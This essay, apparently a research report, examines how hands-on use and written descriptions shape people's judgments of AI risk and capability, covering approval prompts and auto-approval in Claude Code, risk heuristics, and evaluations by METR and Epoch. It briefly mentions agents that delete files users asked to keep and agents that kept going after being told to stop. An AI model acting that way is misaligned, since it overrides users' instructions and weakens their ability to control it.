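Hertwig and Wulff note that an early warning has the advantage of shaping the first choice, which then becomes the default for later ones. Someone who begins by checking everything an agent does will keep checking until she decides to stop, while someone who begins without checks has to decide to add them, and has less reason to with each uneventful day.

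How much descriptions influence people depends on the complexity of the task. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found that descriptions made little difference in simple tasks, which people could learn quickly by trying them. Descriptions helped more in harder tasks, where learning by trial was slow. In the most complex tasks their influence fell again, because the descriptions were hard to understand. Lejarraga and Gonzalez had found that people neglected descriptions however complex they were, but that study made only the wording more complex and kept the task the same.

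Agents do varied work, and users cannot easily discover all the ways they fail by trying them out, so a short description should still be very useful. The warning "This agent sometimes deletes files you told it to keep" is more likely to affect what someone does than a long safety report containing the same fact.

People also have to notice a warning for it to work. In the laboratory it appears on an almost empty screen, but people often overlook the labels on products they know well. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes this as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings: the more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, recall or obey a warning about it. However, people's sense of familiarity with a product is only loosely related to how much they have used it.

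### Auto-approval and interruptions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how users treat frequent warnings as they gain experience. For a long time, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could also turn on auto-approval to let it work without asking, and they could interrupt it at any point.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

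The rise in auto-approval is what we would expect from the button experiments. Each session without damage makes the prompts seem less necessary, even though a few hundred sessions are far too few to reveal a very rare failure. On this reading, users are growing complacent, and they interrupt more only because they have given up the chance to reject actions beforehand.

Anthropic instead favors the interpretation that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. A beginner approves each step and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches what it does and steps in when something goes wrong. Figures from Anthropic's own staff suggest that some of the extra trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But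 the success rate on hard tasks is a poor measure of the risk of rare damage.

The reasons for interrupting don't clearly support either reading. Anthropic had its Claude model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Of these, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons.

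Both trends may also have causes unrelated to vigilance. Anthropic notes that manual approval is the default for new users, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

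To tell complacency from better supervision, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and know which of the agent's actions were harmful. They could insert harmless imitations of dangerous actions at random. Users who are getting better at supervising should catch a growing share of these imitations, and their interruptions should cluster around risky steps. If users are becoming complacent, that share should fall, even while they interrupt more often overall.

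### Approval fatigue

People may also stop reading prompts because there are so many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The rate was 97% in a later count. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since careful users would also accept nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were safe.

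An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Among all testers, about 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

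The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, a decline from 17% to 5% is hard to reconcile with people getting better at reviewing prompts as they go. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about experienced users, because it covered single sessions and everyone in it was approving step by step. If anything, the decline suggests that people who turn the prompts off give up less protection than they appear to.

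The experiment also does not separate fatigue from the effect of safe experience, since 50 harmless prompts in a row are both tedious and reassuring. Giving testers a break would help to tell the two apart, because tired testers should catch more dangerous commands afterwards, while testers who had learned to trust the agent should keep approving them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often, because people can disagree about the best approach even when every option is safe. But users also see plans less often, and they see them before the work begins, when descriptions should have the most influence, judging by the button experiments.

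In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Many people will therefore never spend time approving each step, so their use of automatic approval will be weaker evidence of what experience has taught them.

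## What comes to mind and how it feels

Users who answer a survey on how risky AI agents are probably haven't kept count of the agents' failures. Psychologists have proposed two shortcuts they may use instead. Under the availability heuristic, people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Under the affect heuristic, they judge it by how good or bad the thing makes them feel. People can use both shortcuts for things they have only read about as well as things they have experienced, so neither automatically gives hands-on use the larger effect.

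### Judging by examples

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) give everyday examples of the heuristic in *Availability*. A person can estimate her town's divorce rate by recalling divorces among people she knows, or judge how likely a politician is to lose an election by imagining ways it could happen. Availability can therefore come from imagination as well as memory, so someone who can easily picture an AI system shutting down a power grid may think it likely without having heard of a case.

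People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. The typical guess was that first place was twice as common. People can recall words that start with K much more easily than words with K in third place.

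People also remember some of a chatbot's errors better than others. A user may remember for months that a chatbot told her to put glue on a pizza, but she won't remember a wrong date that she copied into a report without noticing. If she judges by the errors she can recall, she may conclude that chatbots make silly mistakes that anyone would spot.

### What people recall and how easily they recall it

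In another experiment from 1973, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, or a list with the sexes reversed. They tended to say that the list had more names of the sex with the famous names. They also recalled about 50% more of the famous names than of the others. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) point out in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* that people may have judged either by how easily the famous names came to mind or by the names they recalled, most of which were famous.

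To test whether people judge themselves by what they recall or by how easily they recall it, Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 women at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively or unassertively. Most people can easily think of 6 such occasions but struggle to reach 12. If people judge by content, a woman who has just listed 12 assertive acts should consider herself more assertive than one who has listed 6. If they judge by ease, her struggle to find 12 should make her doubt that she is assertive.

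Women who described 6 assertive acts rated their own assertiveness at 6.3 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for those who described 12. Those who described unassertive acts rated themselves at 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 158 students. In a third, participants could blame distracting music for their difficulty recalling examples. They then based their ratings on the number of examples and rated themselves as more assertive after 12 than after 6, according to Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998).

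If the same thing happened with AI, asking a nervous user to list 12 chatbot failures might calm her, because she would run out after four or five. Later research gives little reason to count on this. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized average effect, but estimated that up to a third of it could come from journals' preference for positive results. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

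Attempts to repeat the original experiment have gone worse. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. All but the assertiveness experiment succeeded. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* reports another failure, with 661 participants. In three of its four experiments, people found the longer task harder, but this made no difference to how assertive or confident they said they were. Predictions about how people judge AI risk should therefore rest on which examples they recall, and only lightly on how hard the examples were to recall.

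### Newspapers and causes of death

The best-known evidence that availability distorts judgments of risk comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but the students on average thought tornadoes killed more. When other participants estimated the number of deaths from each cause, they overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones.

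Lichtenstein and colleagues also measured how a local newspaper covered these deaths over 184 days. The newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them 15 times the space, although suicide was the more common cause of death. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Many textbook writers have since concluded that dramatic news makes people overestimate dramatic risks.

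The finding that newspapers overreport dramatic deaths has held up better than the finding that their readers overestimate how common those deaths are. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared the 1978 data with two later data sets, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. The media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths in all three. But only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated dramatic causes of death relative to quiet ones, and the combined data favored the view that people don't make this error. The amount of media coverage predicted people's estimates only in the original data, while the deaths they recalled in their own social circle predicted them in all three.

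Pachur examined only estimates of how many people die, and notes that news coverage may still influence how concerned people are or how risky something seems to them.

### Acquaintances and dread

Most people know someone who died of cancer, but few know anyone whom an AI system has seriously harmed. It therefore matters what people base their judgments on when they can't recall any cases, and *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) offers some evidence about this.

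Pachur and colleagues showed 33 students in Basel pairs of cancers and asked which one killed more people in Switzerland. The students also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer, and rated each cancer on 12 characteristics that together measure dread. The researchers then tested two rules for predicting each student's answers. One picked the cancer that had killed more of the student's acquaintances, and the other picked the cancer the student dreaded more. On the pairs where both rules gave an answer, the acquaintance rule matched 74% of the students' choices and the dread rule matched 54%, little better than chance.

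Dread mattered more when the students decided how much public money the government should spend to prevent one death from each cancer. The typical answer was 35,000 Swiss francs for leukemia and 22,500 for lung cancer. The two rules did about equally well here, with 60% for the rule based on acquaintances and 62% for the rule based on dread.

A second study used 85 students and the 41 causes of death from the American research. The acquaintance rule again predicted frequency judgments better than dread did, by 82% to 77%. When a group of students instead chose the cause with the "higher risk of dying from it", the gap was about two points and could have been chance. The shift was small but in the same direction as in the first study. Survey questions about how often AI systems fail and about how risky they are may therefore measure somewhat different things in the same person. When Pachur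 and colleagues added cases that the students remembered from news, films and novels to the acquaintance rule, it predicted frequency judgments much less well.

The acquaintance rule often gives no answer. For about three quarters of the cancer pairs, the students knew the same number of victims of both cancers, usually none. In the second study, the largest group of students (35%) seemed to go by acquaintances first and fall back on dread when that failed. Another 32% seemed to blend the two.

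People who know no victims of AI may fall back on dread in the same way, which can mislead them. Lung cancer killed about 2,760 people a year in Switzerland and bone cancer about 38, but the students dreaded bone cancer more, rating it 4.9 on a seven-point scale against 4.0 for lung cancer. Across the cancers, choosing the more dreaded one identified the deadlier one no more often than chance. Dread was a better guide in the second list, which included risks as different as heart disease and fireworks. There, it matched the deadlier risk up to 77% of the time.

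Most of these participants were young women at one university. Pachur and colleagues measured their memories and feelings without changing them, so the results cannot establish what caused the judgments. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005), an earlier comparison, found that recall of acquaintances explained people's judgments no better than another explanation, that people keep rough track of how common things are and then guess too close to the middle.

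### One harm, two reactions

Availability predicts that vivid news will make a rare harm seem more likely, while the description–experience gap predicts that safe use will make it seem less likely. Someone who reads the news and also uses an agent every day would seem to refute one of these predictions.

Suppose a law firm clerk uses an agent to email documents to clients, and on average it sends one email in 5,000 to the wrong person. It has sent 1,500 emails for her without a mistake, which is unremarkable, since 74% of clerks would see no mistakes in that many emails. Then she reads that an agent at another firm sent a woman's divorce file to her husband.

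A colleague asks her how often agents do this sort of thing. The divorce file comes to mind at once, and she guesses one email in 500, ten times the true rate. That afternoon she lets the agent send 30 documents without checking the addresses. She overestimates the rate, as availability predicts, but her behavior fits underweighting. Players in the earlier gambling experiments also overestimated the chance of a rare loss and went on risking it.

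She is also answering two different questions. Her colleague asked about agents in general, and the story is the most striking thing she knows about them. When she sends her own documents, she is relying on one agent that has always got the address right. It is reasonable for her to think that her agent is better than the ones she guessed about. If it failed once in 500 emails, it would have had only a 5% chance of sending 1,500 without a mistake. But she is wrong to treat the same record as evidence that it never fails, because an agent that fails once in 5,000 emails would probably also send 1,500 without a mistake.

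The two reactions may also come at different times. She might check every address on the day she reads the story, check half of them the next week, and stop by the end of the month, much as people in Haifa gradually returned to restaurants. Her employer could test this by asking staff for their estimates and comparing the answers with a log of what they checked. The prediction from safe experience would fail if she were still checking every address six months later, after thousands of correct emails, and the prediction from availability would fail if her estimate never rose. Given Pachur's results, it is quite possible that her estimate wouldn't rise after a newspaper story, though that would be more surprising if someone at the next desk had sent the misdirected file.

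### The affect heuristic

Feelings can also link judgments that have no logical connection. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that people often consult an overall good or bad impression of a thing because that is quicker than weighing its pros and cons or searching memory for examples.

Their evidence starts with surveys, where the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they usually think it is. In the real world, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, since society rarely tolerates an activity that is both dangerous and useless. A single feeling about the technology would explain the survey answers. Someone who likes mobile phones would rate their benefits high and their risks low, and someone who dislikes them would do the reverse.

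If so, the link should be stronger when people have no time to reason. Finucane and colleagues had 54 students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Among them, the correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37, compared with −0.12 among students who could take their time. (A correlation of −1 means the two ratings move in exactly opposite directions, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The difference was less clear when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead (−0.45 compared with −0.33).

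The second experiment is closer to what happens when people learn about AI. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. A passage on nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10. The passage also raised the average benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, although it didn't discuss benefits. Passages that praised a technology's benefits lowered the average risk rating for all three technologies.

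Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. A passage moved its target rating in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, didn't change in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. The overall result still seems sound, since *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports that two larger studies reproduced it.

It is less certain that feelings are responsible, because neither of the original experiments measured them. A student who reads that the country depends on nuclear power might reason that engineers must have made it fairly safe. Or she might answer whichever question she gets with her overall verdict on nuclear power. Finucane and colleagues accept that such reasoning may play a part. The time-pressure experiment is evidence that it isn't the whole explanation, because students with less time to reason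 showed a stronger link.

A tenant who asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord and gets a good one learns something about the chatbot's benefits but almost nothing about who can read what she typed. The affect heuristic nonetheless predicts that she will worry less about her privacy. It predicts something similar for someone who has only read a glowing review of the chatbot, and the Oregon students did change their minds after reading a single paragraph. Using a chatbot may have a stronger effect than reading about one, since each good answer renews the pleasant feeling, but these experiments did not compare the two.

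### Dread, unfamiliarity and control

From the 1970s on, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why some risks feel worse than others, even when they kill fewer people. They asked people to rate many hazards on a long list of characteristics, then looked for characteristics that went together. This is known as psychometric research on risk.

Slovic called one group of characteristics dread. People dread hazards that they see as involuntary, hard to control, likely to be fatal, unfair in who bears the risk, or able to kill many people at once. They tend to rate these hazards as high-risk and want them strictly regulated. The other group, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, that scientists do not understand well, or that cause harm only after a delay.

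These ratings don't always match beliefs about how many people a hazard kills. Pachur and colleagues recount a 1979 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which people gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths and the highest rating of risk. Respondents apparently considered its potential for disaster as well as its usual death toll. Someone can likewise consistently believe that AI has killed very few people and that it is one of the greatest risks.

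Using an AI system changes only some of these characteristics. A chatbot stops being new after a few weeks. Its user has chosen it, and can reword a question, ignore an answer or close the window. But using it doesn't affect whether somebody could design a weapon with a more powerful system, or whether she would have any say in that. So the psychometric findings suggest that use should lower how risky she rates AI in her own tasks, and have much less effect on her rating of catastrophic risks.

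People can feel more familiar with an AI system, and more in control of it, than they really are. A user who knows every menu of an app may have no idea how the model behind it works, and using the app doesn't make harms that take years to appear any easier to see. Summer Yue presumably felt in control of her agents until they kept going after she told them to stop.

Psychometric studies also compare hazards with one another, usually using a whole group's average ratings. People in these studies tend to rate uncontrollable hazards as riskier, but that doesn't show that a particular person would rate an AI system as less risky if its maker added an off switch. The characteristics of hazards are also hard to separate. People mostly choose things they expect to benefit from, so the benefit alone could account for the lower risk ratings of hazards they choose.

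### A chatbot and a frozen bank account

A man might practice Spanish with a chatbot for half an hour every evening. He chose it, he enjoys it, and he can shrug off a wrong answer. When he thinks of the chatbot, he remembers pleasant conversations and perhaps a few odd translations. On every account so far, he should see less risk in it than someone who has only read about it.

Then an AI system at his bank mistakes his holiday purchases for fraud and freezes his account for four days. He didn't choose the system, he can't see how it works, and he can't overrule it. The freeze is the only one of its decisions he can remember, because he never noticed the thousands of payments it let through. He will probably tell his friends, who will then know someone it happened to. He is also angry, so the affect heuristic predicts that he will dismiss the system's benefits, although it may have stopped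 several thieves from emptying his account.

Underweighting gives no clear prediction about the bank case. Years of normal payments would have kept him from thinking about a freeze before it happened. Afterward, he has experienced one bad outcome, but underweighting shows up in choices, and his only choice about the system is whether to change banks.

Nearly all of these mechanisms could explain why chatbot users are relaxed and bank customers are angry, so a survey that found this pattern could not show which mechanism was responsible. Cases where the mechanisms should have different effects are more informative. Suppose an employer orders its staff to use an agent that turns out to save each of them an hour a day. The affect heuristic predicts that they will come to see it as less risky, but their lack of choice should keep their risk ratings up. Or suppose the man's sister pays a large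 fine because she trusted a chatbot's tax advice, while he goes on enjoying his Spanish lessons. His enjoyment should keep his rating of the risk low, but her fine should raise his estimate of how often chatbots mislead people.

The table compares the man's view of each system with the view of someone who has only read about it. The last column lists results to look for in trials of AI use. A later section describes some of these trials.

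| Mechanism | The chatbot he enjoys | The system that froze his account | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweighting after safe experience | He acts as if the risk were lower and checks fewer answers | No clear prediction | After months without a visible error, users check as often as they did at the start |
| Availability: which cases people recall | Lower estimate of how often it does harm, unless someone he knows has suffered harm | Higher estimate | People who know a victim give the same estimates as people who don't |
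| Availability: how easily people recall them | Lower, if he struggles to think of failures | Higher, because the freeze comes to mind at once | People who must list 12 failures rate the risk higher than people who must list 2 |
| Affect heuristic | Lower, even for risks that his use tells him nothing about | Higher, with a lower rating of its benefits | Users see more benefit and feel better about the system, but rate its risks no lower |
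| Dread | Lower for his own use, little change for AI catastrophes | Higher, if the freeze could cost him his home or his job | People rate systems that could cause a disaster no higher than systems that do the same total harm in small accidents |
| Unfamiliarity | Lower as he gets used to it | Higher, because he cannot see how it works | New and long-standing users with equally good results rate the risk the same |
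| Control and voluntariness | Lower | Higher | People who receive a way to opt out or overrule the system, by random assignment, rate its risk the same as people who don't |

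## Judging what AI can do from one's own tasks

The man who practices Spanish with a chatbot every evening has good evidence about its Spanish. If he wonders whether it could also check his tax return, he has to guess from the conversations he remembers. Every user has to guess like this, because nobody can try a general-purpose system on every possible task. The claim's fourth premise, that people carry their experience over to AI in general, depends partly on how people make these guesses. The guesses concern perceived capability rather than perceived risk, which the next section covers.

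### From one answer to the next

People guess whether a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) will answer a question correctly from what they have seen it get right or wrong on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function.

In online surveys by Vafa and colleagues, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used AI tests, and covered subjects from law and chemistry to puzzles about soccer players who swap positions. The researchers collected 18,972 examples. Participants saw a single answer and didn't choose the question, so the surveys resemble a demonstration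 more than hands-on use.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those. As a result, their data overstate how readily people generalize, but contain many more examples of it.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, the trained model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. People are unlikely to think better of a language model's chemistry because it correctly answers a basic question about color, but they are more likely to change their minds about its chemistry if it gets the color wrong.

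Using one correct answer to predict the next would be a sensible way to judge a person, but it worked badly for Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. The model calculated an economic quantity correctly, then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also worked out where one soccer player ended up after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

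### When a better model is worse to rely on

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The second model does at least as well on every question. But someone who has used the first model for a while will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. Someone who has seen the second do multivariable calculus will assume it can also do single-variable. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

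To check whether anything similar happened with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well their answers matched people's expectations:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the probability a person assigns, after seeing one answer, to the model getting the next question right, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score rewards confidence when the model is right and doubt when it is wrong. The number α sets how much wrong answers count. A person with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 suits someone who will use it at 50% confidence, and α = 99 suits someone who needs 99%.

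At the 50% threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.569, after rescaling to run from 0 to 1) and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). GPT-4 was more capable, but its right answers made people too confident about questions it then got wrong.

The difference at 99% is small, and the beliefs in the calculation came from the trained model's predictions, not from people who had seen these eight models work. A regular user has also seen hundreds of answers rather than one. The eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The calculus example doesn't depend on them, because it applies to any model whose abilities are uneven in ways people don't expect.

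### People as the yardstick

People may generalize this way because it works when they judge other people. Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test with 585 pairs of questions, drawn from school chemistry and logic puzzles and answered by either language models or 15 people. Participants knew they might see either kind of answer, but not which kind they were seeing. Their expectations fitted the humans better. When they felt sure that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. Growing confidence was also a less reliable sign with the language models.

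Participants couldn't tell whether a human or a machine had answered, so they couldn't adjust their expectations. The test therefore shows that people's ordinary expectations suit humans better than machines, but people might still be able to learn different expectations for machines. The test also covered only two kinds of question.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the explanation more directly in *Human Learning about AI*. They proposed that people project human difficulty onto AI, so they infer a great deal about a system's overall ability when it fails at something people find easy or succeeds at something people find hard. In their laboratory experiments, this distorted participants' beliefs and could lead them to make poor decisions about whether to use the AI. In a field experiment, a parenting-advice chatbot gave some unhelpful answers that resembled what people expected to hear and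 some that didn't. Both kinds were equally uninformative about the chatbot's quality, but the unexpected ones reduced trust more and made people less likely to keep using it.

People seem to expect AI to make the choices a person would, as well as to find the same tasks difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose when making decisions on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. For someone deciding how much to leave to an AI agent, misjudging its choices could matter more than misjudging its ability in chemistry.

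*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier experiment, found that people still expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated after seeing evidence that they weren't.

The unevenness has since become harder to notice. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be close to human experts on most intellectual work at a computer, but still well short of them in some important areas. He no longer finds that these gaps consist of simple errors or invented facts. If he is right, users rarely see the mistakes on easy tasks that they reacted to most strongly in the earlier studies. A user who never sees such a mistake may conclude that the system is good at everything.

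### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

When people do see mistakes, they may reject a system that is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed this in *Algorithm Aversion*. In most of their experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's.

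Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Researchers now call this reluctance algorithm aversion. It doesn't seem to be a general dislike of machines. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people who had not watched an algorithm make mistakes gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person.

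Algorithm aversion and the complacency in the button experiments followed very different experiences. Almost every forecast misses by some amount, so anyone who watches a forecasting model sees it err repeatedly. An office worker whose agent has handled 1,000 invoices without a visible mistake has seen no reason to distrust it. Algorithm aversion applies better when a tool is new, or to work where imperfections are obvious, such as translation into the user's own language.

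### Misjudging one's own results

People can also be wrong about tasks they have done themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 programmers who worked on large software projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

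The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Afterward, they still believed that AI had reduced it by about 20%. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, that means they expected to need 76 minutes, needed 119, and later thought they had needed about 80.

The programmers were experts doing familiar work, and they could see their own results. But each programmer did each task only once, either with AI allowed or without it, so she never found out how long it would have taken the other way. METR could compare the two conditions because it had randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI. The programmers had to rely on how the work felt, and waiting for an AI to write code may feel quicker than writing it oneself.

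The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

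The 2025 trial is not good evidence that AI slows programmers down today. Its finding about self-assessment holds up better, because even with faster tools, programmers still don't know how long the same task would have taken them without AI. They might now be underestimating the time they save.

Using AI can also lower people's expectations of it. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), students developed research proposals in teams, some with AI and some with only human collaborators. Those assigned to work with AI found it more helpful than they had expected (3.57 on a five-point scale, up from 3.25) but thought it saved less time than expected (3.21, down from 3.53). Reviewers gave the AI-assisted proposals almost the same marks as the others (a difference of 0.04 points out of five). The other teams had human help instead, so this doesn't show that the AI was no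 help. Only 19 participants worked with AI, and not all of them answered both questionnaires, so the changes in their ratings are weak evidence.

### The case for testing on real work

Someone who distrusts her own impressions could use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with public scores. These are descriptions, and they have weaknesses too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models to do well on them.

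Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own work. In the first round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

The next round, in November 2026, included their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a manager who looked only at the index would have had little reason to prefer either. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

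Grading by hand also showed Epoch's staff how the models fell short. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so Epoch could not have relied on them for the grading.

Epoch's ranking may not hold for other kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) describes a similar profile for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A law firm choosing a model would learn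 more from trying both models on its own contracts than from any of these rankings.

A firm judging AI from its own tasks would need to compare finished work with an explicit standard, as Epoch's staff did. METR's programmers also judged AI on work they knew well, but they estimated from memory how much time they had saved. To find out whether AI saves time, a firm has to time some contracts with it and some without, choosing at random which contracts use AI.

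### When experience goes out of date

In the gambling experiments, the odds behind each button stayed the same, so an early press was as informative as a late one, but AI systems change. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out for itself how unfamiliar, game-like environments operate. When it came out in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 99.9%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

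The 100% came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The software around a model can evidently affect its performance greatly, so two people who use the same model through different products may disagree about how good it is without either being wrong.

Someone who gave a chatbot a puzzle of this kind in March and concluded that AI couldn't handle unfamiliar problems was right at the time. If she then stopped using it, her impression became wrong without her noticing. The hot-stove effect can therefore mislead even someone whose early impression was accurate. When the system keeps changing, it makes sense to give recent experience more weight, even though this looked like a flaw when the odds were fixed.

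A good record can become outdated too. A clerk whose agent has sent her emails correctly for a year has probably relied on several versions of the underlying model. The newest may make fewer mistakes, or different ones, and she has little experience with it. Descriptions also become outdated, and a benchmark table from March would now mislead anyone who trusted it. But the table has a date on it, while people may well not remember which version of a chatbot gave them a bad answer.

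VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that different experience of AI now divides the public from the people who build it. They contrast a manager who has little time to experiment, uses AI mainly for searches and emails, and can't understand the excitement with an Anthropic employee who watches the models improve all day. AI companies' staff also work with new models weeks before the public can. The two characters are journalistic illustrations, but Anthropic has since surveyed both groups.

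### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

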